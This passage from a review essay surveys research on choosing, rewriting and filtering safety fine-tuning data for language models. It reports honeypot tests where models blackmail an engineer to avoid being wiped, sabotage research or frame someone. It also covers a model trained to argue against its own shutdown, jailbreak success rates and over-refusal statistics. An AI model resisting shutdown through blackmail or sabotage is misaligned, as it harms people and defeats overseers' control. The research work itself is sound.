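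The main experiments also appear to use the base version of Llama 2, which had no refusal training to lose. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models, including models already trained as assistants, with 50 and 100 examples. Selected examples beat random ones in all eight comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.23 points on the harm score.

### When the pool itself is unsafe

Randomly chosen examples can only be as good as the pool they come from, and some safety pools are bad. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, about the proportion of refusals in LIMA. They took the safety examples from one of two public datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails. The table shows attack success rates as percentages, averaged over seven tasks and three safety tests. "Balanced refusals" is Pham and colleagues' selection method.

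| Pool and model | No safety examples | Random | Balanced refusals | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 13.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Aegis, Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 37.8 | 32.9 | 30.0 |
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 27.9 | 13.7 |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| BeaverTails, Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 71.7 | 62.4 |

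Random examples from Aegis helped all three models. They gave 80 per cent of DataRx's gain for Llama and 84 per cent for Mistral, but only 37 per cent for Qwen. Every model was less safe with random examples from BeaverTails than with no safety examples.

The likely reason is that some BeaverTails responses comply with the harmful request. In one, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the response starts to explain the easiest way. Fang and colleagues had the same problem even though they had removed every response labelled unsafe. When BeaverTails examples made up a tenth of the training data, Llama 3's average rate of unsafe answers was 31.6 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent without them.

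DataRx avoids this partly by keeping only refusals of harmful requests, which effectively removes unsafe examples from the pool. The model then answers each remaining request, and DataRx uses the model's internal states to measure how much more the dataset's response resembles a refusal than the model's own answer does. It adds the examples with the largest gaps to the training set.

Comparing DataRx with random choice therefore tests a filter and a ranking together. The balanced-refusals column helps to separate their effects, because that method also keeps only refusals. On BeaverTails, the balanced-refusals method achieves 64 to 73 per cent of DataRx's improvement over random choice. A random draw from the refusals alone would have been a cleaner control, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one.

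The source of the examples often mattered more than how they were selected. For Llama and Mistral, random examples from Aegis worked better than the ones DataRx picked from BeaverTails.

Selecting the longest responses was the most successful simple rule for instruction following, but it worked very badly for safety. When examples came from Aegis, it gave Llama an attack success rate of 53.7 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for random choice. Refusals tend to be short, so the rule probably favours responses that engage with the request.

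The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report one number per setting, with no spread over repeated draws, and a second table in the paper lists 17.2 instead of 13.7 for DataRx with Llama and BeaverTails. The larger gaps are too wide for this to matter much, but the difference of about one point between DataRx and balanced refusals for Qwen on Aegis could easily be chance.

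### Requests that the model gets wrong

DataRx is based on the idea that a model learns little from training on requests it already refuses. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting harmful requests from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so the two training sets differed only in their requests. All three models became safer when trained on the requests they had answered unsafely.

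This is good evidence that the choice of requests matters, but it compares two extremes. A random subset would contain some of each kind, so the advantage over it would presumably be smaller.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) make that comparison for a related rule in *PolicyAlign*. They give a strong language model a written safety policy and have it generate requests that would violate the policy. The model in training then learns to answer without the policy as it would if it were given the policy. No person writes or chooses any responses.

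To rank the requests, they collect two answers to each from the same model, one with the policy and one without. The score for a request *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *L*(own answer) − *L*(policy answer),

where *L* is the average log-probability per token that the model, without the policy, gives to the answer. A high score means that the policy would change the model's behaviour a great deal. Wu and colleagues keep the highest-scoring requests, and they compared this with random selection under the same training budget on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant.

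| Attack success rate (%) | Before training | Random requests | Selected requests | Random's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 62.3 | 25.9 | 12.4 | 73% |
| Fortress | 61.0 | 28.0 | 15.8 | 73% |

Random choice gave almost three-quarters of the improvement that selection did on both tests, close to its share at 150 examples in Pham and colleagues' experiment. But selection left roughly half as many successful attacks as random choice. For a developer with no safety data, getting some matters more than how it is chosen. For one whose assistant will face millions of hostile requests, halving the remaining failures is a large benefit.

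The same caution applies to the 98 per cent in the earlier table. Once random examples have removed most of the harm, even a perfect selection method can add little by this measure. Training with 500 selected examples still let through about a tenth fewer attacks than training with 500 random ones, but the difference is within the error ranges.

Fang and colleagues also favour requests that the model answers unsafely, but they do not test this choice against random selection. Each model generates its own safety requests and answers, and a classifier flags the unsafe answers, which usually make up less than 10 per cent of the set. They replace these answers with refusals and, where they can, draw half the training examples from this group. The argument is sensible, since a random draw would include few difficult cases.

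The closest test in the paper compares dropping the difficult cases with keeping them in corrected form. Llama 3's average rate of unsafe answers was 6.3 per cent with no safety examples, 5.0 per cent when Fang and colleagues dropped the difficult cases, and 0.6 per cent when they kept and corrected them. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which was much safer to begin with, all three rates were below 1 per cent. The Llama result shows that the corrected cases were valuable, but not that half is the right proportion. A random draw of corrected examples would also have included some difficult cases, and might have been enough.

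DataRx does compare its ranking with a random draw from data generated this way. The attack success rate against Llama was 12.0 per cent with randomly chosen examples and 3.4 per cent with those chosen by the ranking. For Mistral, the rates were 53.7 and 50.3 per cent. Even though the ranking is built around a model's own weaknesses, it helped Llama far more than Mistral.

### Very small sets from large pools

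The most striking claims for selection come from studies of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that some of these models show a strong internal signal of refusal while they think about a harmful request, but that the signal collapses just before the answer begins. From a pool of about 40,000 training examples, the researchers selected the 700 with the largest collapse.

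Training on those 700 examples, fewer than 2 per cent of the pool, lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 19 to 6 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 38 to 6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. That was most of the benefit of training on the whole pool, which lowered attack success to 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

That doesn't show that the selection was responsible, because Yin and colleagues did not train on a random 700. They also compared the 700 with about 21,600 examples chosen by keywords and 5,600 chosen by a judge model, but those sets differed in size as well as selection method. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, 500 random examples gave 98 per cent of the gain from 500 selected ones. A random 700 might have done nearly as well here too, although the models and the pool are different.

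Wang, Tu and colleagues used a longer selection process in *STAR-1* (2025). They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. A reasoning model, given the relevant safety policy, then answered each request. GPT-4o graded the answers for safety, use of the right policy rules and sound reasoning, and 2,368 received full marks on all three. Finally, the researchers removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

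To test the grading, Wang and colleagues compared these 1,000 examples with 1,000 that had middling grades. The figures are the average percentage of safe answers on four tests.

| Model | Before training | Middling grades | Top grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 35.8 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| 7 billion parameters | 45.4 | 83.9 | 93.3 |

The grades clearly measured something useful, but the middling examples still gave 74 per cent of the gain for the smaller model and 80 per cent for the larger one.

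Neither set is a random draw from the 40,961. Wang and colleagues did train on 1,000 random examples, but they took them from SafeChain, an earlier dataset with different requests and responses. Training on a random 1,000 from their own pool would have isolated the effect of selection, and they had already generated all the answers it needed.

### The cost in needless refusals

A model can pass any test made up only of harmful requests by refusing everything. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that such a model would satisfy every safety metric in the paper, and one of its experiments remains unresolved for this reason. Rules that select the strongest refusals could easily push a model toward refusing everything, so a fair comparison with random selection also has to count refusals of harmless requests.

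The usual test for needless refusals is XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Three of the studies used it. Pham and colleagues found that needless refusals rose as they added more safety examples, which is a reason not to compensate for random selection with a larger set. Selecting examples may also reduce needless refusals directly. Their pool includes a request to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the response treats the user as a would-be robber. Keeping only refusals of harmful requests removes such examples, while a random draw keeps some. Researchers would have to compare needless refusals at the same level of harm to settle whether 205 random examples are as good as 150 selected ones.

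Zhang and colleagues varied the proportion of safety examples in maths training and generally found more needless refusals where attack success was lower. Wu and colleagues report that random and selected requests led to comparable compliance on XSTest, so the selected set's advantage doesn't seem to come from refusing more. Compliance still fell under their full method, from 94.4 per cent before training to 88.8 per cent after it.

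Fang and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not needless refusals. In one of their examples, Llama 3 agrees to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, which they present as a safety failure. A model that learns to refuse such requests will get a better harm score but be less useful to novelists. Yin and colleagues tested attacks and general ability, but they also left out harmless requests that sound harmful.

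*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training on the requests a model found hardest with training on random ones, and measured both attack success and refusals of harmless requests. When the training data contained only harmful requests, the choice made little difference. For an 8-billion-parameter model, attack success on WildJailbreak was 2.1 per cent with hard requests and 3.1 per cent with random ones. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 1.1 and 0.9 per cent. All four fine-tuned models refused between 74 and 94 per cent of harmless requests worded like attacks.

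The researchers then added an equal number of harmless requests worded like attacks. For the larger model, attack success rose to 5.1 per cent with hard requests and 7.9 per cent with random ones. For the smaller model, it rose to 3.4 and 6.8 per cent. Needless refusals of harmless requests worded like attacks fell by 22 to 35 percentage points with hard requests and by 35 to 49 points with random ones. Hard requests therefore protected better against attacks, while random requests let the models recover more helpfulness. Adding the missing harmless examples reduced over-caution far more than changing which harmful ones the model trained on.

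## Rewriting responses instead of choosing among them

If every answer in a pool is mediocre, neither expert selection nor a random draw will yield a good one, so the developer has to produce better ones. A fifth of LIMA's examples were handwritten, and in DPO the quality of the chosen response mattered more than the gap between the two responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced better responses while correcting the behavior of its Claude models. It is the closest public look at what choosing and rewriting each contribute to a leading developer's alignment training.

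### Tests that offer a bad way to reach a goal

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from many developers sometimes behaved very badly in invented workplace scenarios. In the best-known one, the model handles a company's email and has a strong goal, such as serving American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or try to stop Kyle by threatening to expose him. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time.

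Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it contains bait. Kutasov and colleagues used three, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Their misalignment rate is the average over the three. Most of the experiments on training data used Claude Sonnet 4, which started at 22 per cent. Anthropic had pretrained it before publishing the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data could not have included a description of the test.

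The researchers blame a gap in Claude's earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, partly from science fiction. The model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Why filtering for good conduct did so little

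The researchers first tried training the model on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, the model responded to them, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the bait. Training on these transcripts lowered the misalignment rate only to 15 per cent. Filtering with the preference model, which scores responses in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, worked even less well. The researchers suspect that the preference model judged behaviour poorly in these settings.

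They then changed how the model produced its responses by adding instructions to the system prompt (the text a developer places before a conversation), and deleted those instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to admit uncertainty about the right action, work openly within society's rules, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The judge model filtered these transcripts too.

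| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| Same kind of scenarios, best added instructions | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Same method, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | about 1% |

Two sample transcripts show what the instructions changed. In the one generated without the instructions, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing boats discusses its goals at length and rejects, almost in passing, the idea of sabotaging a rival system. When the instructions were included, an assistant that could falsify performance data lists its obligations, calls the performance measure unfair and decides to object through proper channels. A filter that checks only conduct accepts both transcripts. The researchers also repeated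 some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from filtering a model's own responses. Suppose that the model π behaves well in a scenario with probability *p*. Averaged over its good responses *y*, the direction that makes them more probable is

average of ∇ log π(*y*) = ∇ log *p*.

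If *p* = σ(*z*), where *z* is a score that training can raise, this equals (1 − *p*) ∇*z*. The push towards good conduct is therefore proportional to how often the model fails. If a model already behaves well 78 per cent of the time, the push is only 22 per cent as strong as for a model that almost always fails. For an unfiltered random sample of the model's own responses, the average push is zero, because each response appears in the sample, on average, as often as the model already produces it.

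A random set of the same size would thus probably have left the rate near 22 per cent, which suggests that filtering was worth about 7 percentage points. This is an estimate, because the argument covers only the start of training and Kutasov and colleagues didn't train on such a set. The limit on filtering doesn't apply to responses produced under added instructions, since the model would rarely have given them without those instructions.

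### The difficult-advice pipeline

Near-copies of a test can lower the score on that test without changing much else. The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, with no tools and no threat to the assistant itself. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Split Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave, into sections that different prompts can address.
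2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a hard problem, typically one with a tempting shortcut around a norm or some form of oversight.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and revise it, for instance to make the user sound more like a real person.
5. Generate a first response, with added instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

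In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. The limit is 10 per cent, set after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant won't name a new figure and explains why operators and executives should share that decision. It suggests letting automation act immediately only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

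Training on three million tokens of this advice lowered the misalignment rate as far as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data had. Kutasov and colleagues then removed individual steps from the pipeline. The rate was 2 per cent when they skipped revising the prompts, which is within the error bars of the full pipeline, and 19 per cent when they skipped the final rewrite of the responses.

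Removing the last step comes close to testing the original responses against the rewritten ones. Training on the original responses lowered the rate from 22 to 19 per cent, while training on the rewrites lowered it to about 1 per cent. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the content of the responses, without any selection among existing ones. The result is more striking because the originals had also been generated with instructions to follow the constitution. Such instructions were enough in test-like scenarios but not in the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues don't compare the lengths of the original and rewritten responses, so extra text may account for some of the difference.

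The improved responses were written by Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that misbehaved 22 per cent of the time when baited, rather than by a human expert. The researchers preferred it to the more capable Opus 4, which was more prone to this kind of misconduct. People contributed the constitution and the instructions for each step, including complaints that the simulated users introduced themselves by name and explained too much. They also compared many versions of the data. Human judgement mattered a great deal, but people used it to describe good responses and did not have to pick them out by reading.

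The study has no control model trained on a random subset of a fixed pool. To add one, the researchers could have generated far more rewritten advice than they needed, trained one model on 3 million tokens picked by experts, and trained a second on a random 3 million. Their experiments don't show which model would have done better.

### Results on separate audits

The large test-like set and the advice set have the same score in the table, but their results differed when Kutasov and colleagues ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on the test-like scenarios did not improve the overall result. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

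Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. The scores for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly reflect training on near-copies of that test.

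The researchers suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they tried teaching the reasons without example conversations. They trained a base model on generated articles about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it generic chat training. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents were not about blackmail. The stories describe a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

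In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Results elsewhere are less consistent. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies of this kind of training and notes weaker effects when a model has to resist active pressure.

All these experiments used models that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and Anthropic designed both the honeypots and the audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results from different base models.

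### Stated reasons and open models

A much simpler experiment partly supports the explanation that reasons matter more than actions. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box. They then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. When trained on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3 per cent of these answers. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5 per cent.

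But an irrelevant sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set raised it to 62.5 per cent, and the researchers can't explain why. With other filler sentences, it ranged from 21.5 to 62.5 per cent. The stated reason worked best, but much of its apparent effect may be unrelated to its meaning. This is a reason for caution about the Claude results too, because Kutasov and colleagues report no test of equally elaborate rewrites without ethical reasoning.

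The same technique can teach bad behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy trained another small model to argue against its own shutdown, and the strongest effect came from responses rewritten to spell out its reasons for wanting to continue.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) come closest to replicating the advice recipe on open models. They had Claude Opus 5 generate about 5 million tokens of difficult advice and 40 million tokens of stories. They used the same pipeline to build a control set from a handbook on careful work, which covered topics such as balancing thoroughness with economy and contained no ethics. They trained small add-ons, called adapters, on each set for models of at most 8 billion parameters from four families.

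Neither set contained jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. One pair of jailbreak prompts succeeded 56 per cent of the time against the main model, Qwen3.5-4B. With the usual type of adapter, training on the constitution data lowered that rate to between 2 and 3 per cent over three seeds, while training on the control data raised it above 90 per cent. Training on the control data made the model more vulnerable to three of the four fixed attacks tested. In simulated office work, the constitution adapters also almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information.

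Both sets went through the same rewriting, so the difference must come from what the responses say. That supports the emphasis on content, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the advice, which made up only a ninth of the training text. A stronger version of the constitution adapter, made by subtracting the control adapter from it, raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

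### Who should write the new responses

Rewriting responses doesn't require a stronger model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents invented training methods for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could not use training data from any larger model. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 74 per cent used the target model's own responses, and the best ones reduced all ten failures. A human researcher's idea for reducing deception used almost the same technique as Anthropic. The model answers under a short instruction to be honest, and the developer deletes the instruction before training.

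In a further experiment, an agent working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 could only create data. Its best set had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. The model trained on this set had an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 solutions on the same audit that produced the score, so the 65 per cent is probably inflated. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the 2,400 examples with a random set. Their main runs suggest that the training objective matters more than the data, and that larger sets don't help.

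Training a model on responses rewritten by another model can reduce its accuracy. De la Fuente and Conmy found that a small Qwen model showed the intended trait more strongly when GPT-4.1 rewrote its training responses than when it rewrote them itself, but it also lost more accuracy on difficult science questions. In a larger Qwen model, mixing in ordinary responses that the model had written itself prevented most of a similar loss.

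### Rewriting a random quarter of the bad examples

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between choosing responses and rewriting them. Epifano mixed 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with as many ordinary conversations and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The fine-tuned model showed emergent misalignment on 56 unrelated questions. He then took a random quarter of the bad examples (1,712) and either deleted them or had a model replace each answer with a correct one. He trained each version for the same number of steps, with three seeds.

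| Treatment of a quarter of the bad examples | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 28.5% |
| Random quarter deleted | 26.8% |
| Random quarter deleted, correct answers to new medical questions added | 23.1% |
| Random quarter rewritten | 19.5% |
| Most harmful quarter rewritten | about 16% |

Rewriting helped far more than deletion. The gap was wider with half the bad examples, at 14.1 per cent for rewriting and 26.3 per cent for deletion. Part of the benefit came from adding correct medical answers, since new questions with good answers also helped. Rewording alone probably did little. In a smaller test on a tenth of the bad examples, paraphrasing the answers but keeping the bad advice gave 29.6 per cent, while correcting them gave 24.8 per cent.

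Epifano also compared human and model writers. He replaced the random quarter with the same number of answers to questions about subjects such as bicycles and home repair. Accepted human answers from Stack Exchange gave a rate of 26.3 per cent, hardly better than deletion alone, while a model's rewrites of them gave 21.8 per cent. That difference was not clear under one of his three judge models. Telling the rewriter to be careful and avoid harm had no measurable effect. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's experience, though questions on such practical subjects leave little room for ethical reasoning.

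The last two rows of the table show that correcting a random quarter of the examples lowered the rate by 9 points, and correcting the quarter that a judge model picked as most harmful lowered it by a further 3.5. Random choice therefore gave 72 per cent of the gain, similar to its share when researchers added small numbers of safety examples. On a Gemma model, picking the examples lowered the rate by 2.2 points more than random choice did. When Epifano repeated the experiment with bad financial advice, rewriting a random quarter lowered the rate by 18.9 points, and picking the worst examples gave no measurable further reduction.

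## Filtering out examples that cause bad behaviour

Epifano's model hardly improved when he deleted a random quarter of the bad medical advice from its training data. A developer who knew which examples caused the bad behaviour should do better, and in a clear-cut case a filter can remove the problem entirely. In ordinary training data, though, filters have often done no better than random deletion.

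### A mixture with known culprits

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) checked their tools on a clear-cut case, a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture produced emergent misalignment. They then ranked the examples in several ways, each time removing the 6,000 most suspicious and retraining.

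One ranking used EK-FAC influence scores, and another used a judge model's grades of every example. A third used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states to distinguish responses that show the behaviour from those that don't. The "activation shift" ranking compared how fine-tuning changed the model's internal state on each example with how it changed the internal state on test questions.

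| Examples removed | Bad examples left | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 of 12,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 of 6,000 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 1,751 of 6,000 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 1,942 of 6,000 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 of 6,000 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 163 of 6,000 | 0% |
| All the financial advice | 0 of 6,000 | 0% |

The judge model found 97 per cent of the bad advice, and the 163 examples it missed were too few to cause measurable misalignment. Random removal left a mixture that was still half bad advice, so the lower misalignment rate after random removal probably comes from training on less data.

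Filtering by influence scores worked surprisingly badly. It left fewer bad examples in the data than the activation method, but the resulting models showed twice as much misalignment. With about 800 test answers per model, its advantage over random removal was only about one standard error. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, by contrast, influence scores did slightly better than a harm classifier on a mixture in which half the examples were bad, though that test used different models and different advice.

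### The same tools on ordinary data

Rosser and Lee then turned to the kind of data developers use in practice. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had been through mid-training, a late part of pretraining that concentrates on maths, code, reasoning and instructions. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, sampled to keep the official dataset's mix of categories.

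They picked seven behaviours that the model showed more often after fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, taking a friendly line on China, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked all the examples, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

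Removing the suspected examples generally worked no better than removing random ones, with refusal the main exception. Filtering with the probe did seem to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but that model also scored like the model before fine-tuning on every other behaviour, so its training had probably gone badly. For the both-sides habit, the researchers also removed progressively more of the data, following the judge model's ranking, but the habit declined at the same pace as with random removal.

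The result for "your feelings are valid" is the hardest to explain. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples, roughly 50, combine "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". The researchers removed 2,500 examples they suspected of causing the behaviour, fifty times as many, but the model used the phrase as often as before.

The judge model's instructions may partly explain why it failed. They were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical compliance, which are odd things to look for when the target is bold text or a stock phrase. The same instructions worked almost perfectly on the financial advice, but there the bad half was easy to recognise. A judge model asked just to find examples of the behaviour might have ranked the ordinary data differently, but the instructions wouldn't explain why the probe and the influence scores also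 failed.

### Taught by the data, or already there

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Each example may contribute a little to these behaviours, with no small group responsible. Or the model may already have the behaviours from earlier training, as part of a general assistant character that fine-tuning on almost any assistant data may bring out.

To test this, they trained the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Every behaviour except refusal still appeared, though the model used less bold text and validated feelings less. The model trained only on code still presented both sides of political questions, so it can't have learned that habit from political examples. This result is compatible with both explanations, since code written by an assistant could contain diffuse traces of its other habits.

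Two further checks favour the second explanation. The researchers began the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", a common opening in its own reasoning, and its behaviour became more like the fine-tuned model's and in some cases matched it. They also gave the mid-trained model the beginning of a finished assistant's answer, cut off just before the behaviour would appear. The model mostly continued as the finished assistant did, except when refusing requests or validating feelings.

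Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught both refusal and the validation of feelings, but only refusal responded to filtering. When the researchers added the examples that the probe or the judge model had ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusals returned. This fits the evidence on adding safety examples. But filtering didn't remove the validation of feelings, so whether fine-tuning taught a behaviour doesn't fully explain whether filtering removes it.

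#### Objections to the experiment

Readers raised several objections in the comments on the post, including that the title suggests a conclusion about data filtering in general, even though the experiment did not study filtering pretraining data. The authors agreed that their work has no bearing on pretraining.

Filtering may also have failed partly because of the starting model. Olmo's mid-training data already contains much that resembles the fine-tuning data, including Tülu 3, so deleting an example from the fine-tuning data may leave similar ones in the mid-training data. Rosser and Lee had anticipated this and repeated part of the experiment on a model without mid-training, which they trained for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better on that model, especially for the validation of feelings, but less well than they had expected. Earlier exposure therefore seems to account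 for some of the failure.

The bold-text result is also in dispute. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from the training data, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. One reader ran a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce that share. The model in the replication used bold in 69 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29 per cent in the original, perhaps because the questions or the prompt format differed. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways, so it is only a reason to repeat the test.

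Another weakness is that only 49 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were usable by the researchers' own measure, compared with 14.5 per cent before fine-tuning and 98 per cent for the released Olmo model. When a model is still learning to answer, its behaviour score partly measures how often it gives a usable answer. Deleting any examples could therefore lower the score slightly, which would hide a modest effect of deleting the right ones.

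### Dropping prompts and replacing responses

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the same difficulty with its own models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that Gemini models with only supervised fine-tuning behave much like the finished models on most safety tests. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning strongly shapes safety, which gave the team a practical reason to try filtering the fine-tuning data.

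Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examines two odd behaviours of Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes doubts that the year is 2026 and sometimes resorts to blackmail in a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The team fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data, varying only the source of the responses. Both behaviours appeared when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they were largely absent when the responses were Olmo's originals or new ones from two Chinese models.

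The team then looked for the prompts responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had a response that mentioned a date, and 540 had a response that involved role-play.

| Change to the Gemini-written set | Effect on the habit |
|---|---|
| Drop the date prompts | Date confusion hardly changes |
| Use Olmo's responses for the date prompts | Date confusion disappears |
| Drop the role-play prompts | Blackmail hardly changes |
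| Use Olmo's responses for the role-play prompts | Blackmail disappears |

In the reverse test, Gemini's responses to these small groups were enough to create the habits in a model otherwise trained on Olmo's responses. So the team had found the right examples, but deleting them still didn't help. The model seems to infer the same behaviour from Gemini's other responses, whereas replacing the examples with another model's responses gives it direct evidence of what to do instead. Epifano's comparison of rewriting and deletion also suggests this.

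Blackmail was easier to induce than date confusion. The blackmail rate rose when the team used Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts that at least one of the models had refused, less than 1 per cent of the data. Date confusion rose smoothly as the team replaced a growing random share of Olmo's responses with Gemini's, which suggests that many examples each contribute to it.

### A harmful behaviour traced to preference pairs

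Filtering has worked much better in at least one realistic setting. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied a fault that preference training (DPO) had accidentally introduced. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but often complied when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. For one request to spread false information about a competitor, adding a 50-word limit raised compliance from 0 to 95 per cent.

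To find the cause, the researchers compared the fault with the training data by representing both as directions in the model's internal states. For each of 150 prompts that triggered the fault, they subtracted the average state on the refusal from the average state on the harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get the fault's direction. For each preference pair, they subtracted the state on the rejected response from the state on the chosen one. They then ranked the pairs by how close their directions were to the fault's, with the closest first.

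In the top-ranked pairs, a user asked for something harmful or explicit, often with detailed instructions on style, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had graded the responses, and the one with the highest grade became the chosen response, so such pairs could easily have arisen if GPT-4o rewarded instruction-following.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful responses |
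|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% |

These percentages are reductions relative to training on all the pairs. Xiao and Aranguri also removed random pairs as a control, and deleting a random 8 per cent of the data would be unlikely to cause a 63 per cent fall. The last row is harder to interpret because it involves removing far more data. If each model had supplied an equal share of the responses, dropping four models would remove about 37 per cent of the pairs, so the matching control would be to delete that many at random.

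When Xiao and Aranguri removed the fewest pairs, rankings from a judge model and an adapted version of LESS both worked better than the probe's, but the probe's worked best when they removed 30,000. The probe cost about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge model. Removing the pairs didn't noticeably harm school maths or instruction following, though it slightly increased needless refusals. Swapping the labels slightly reduced accuracy in maths.

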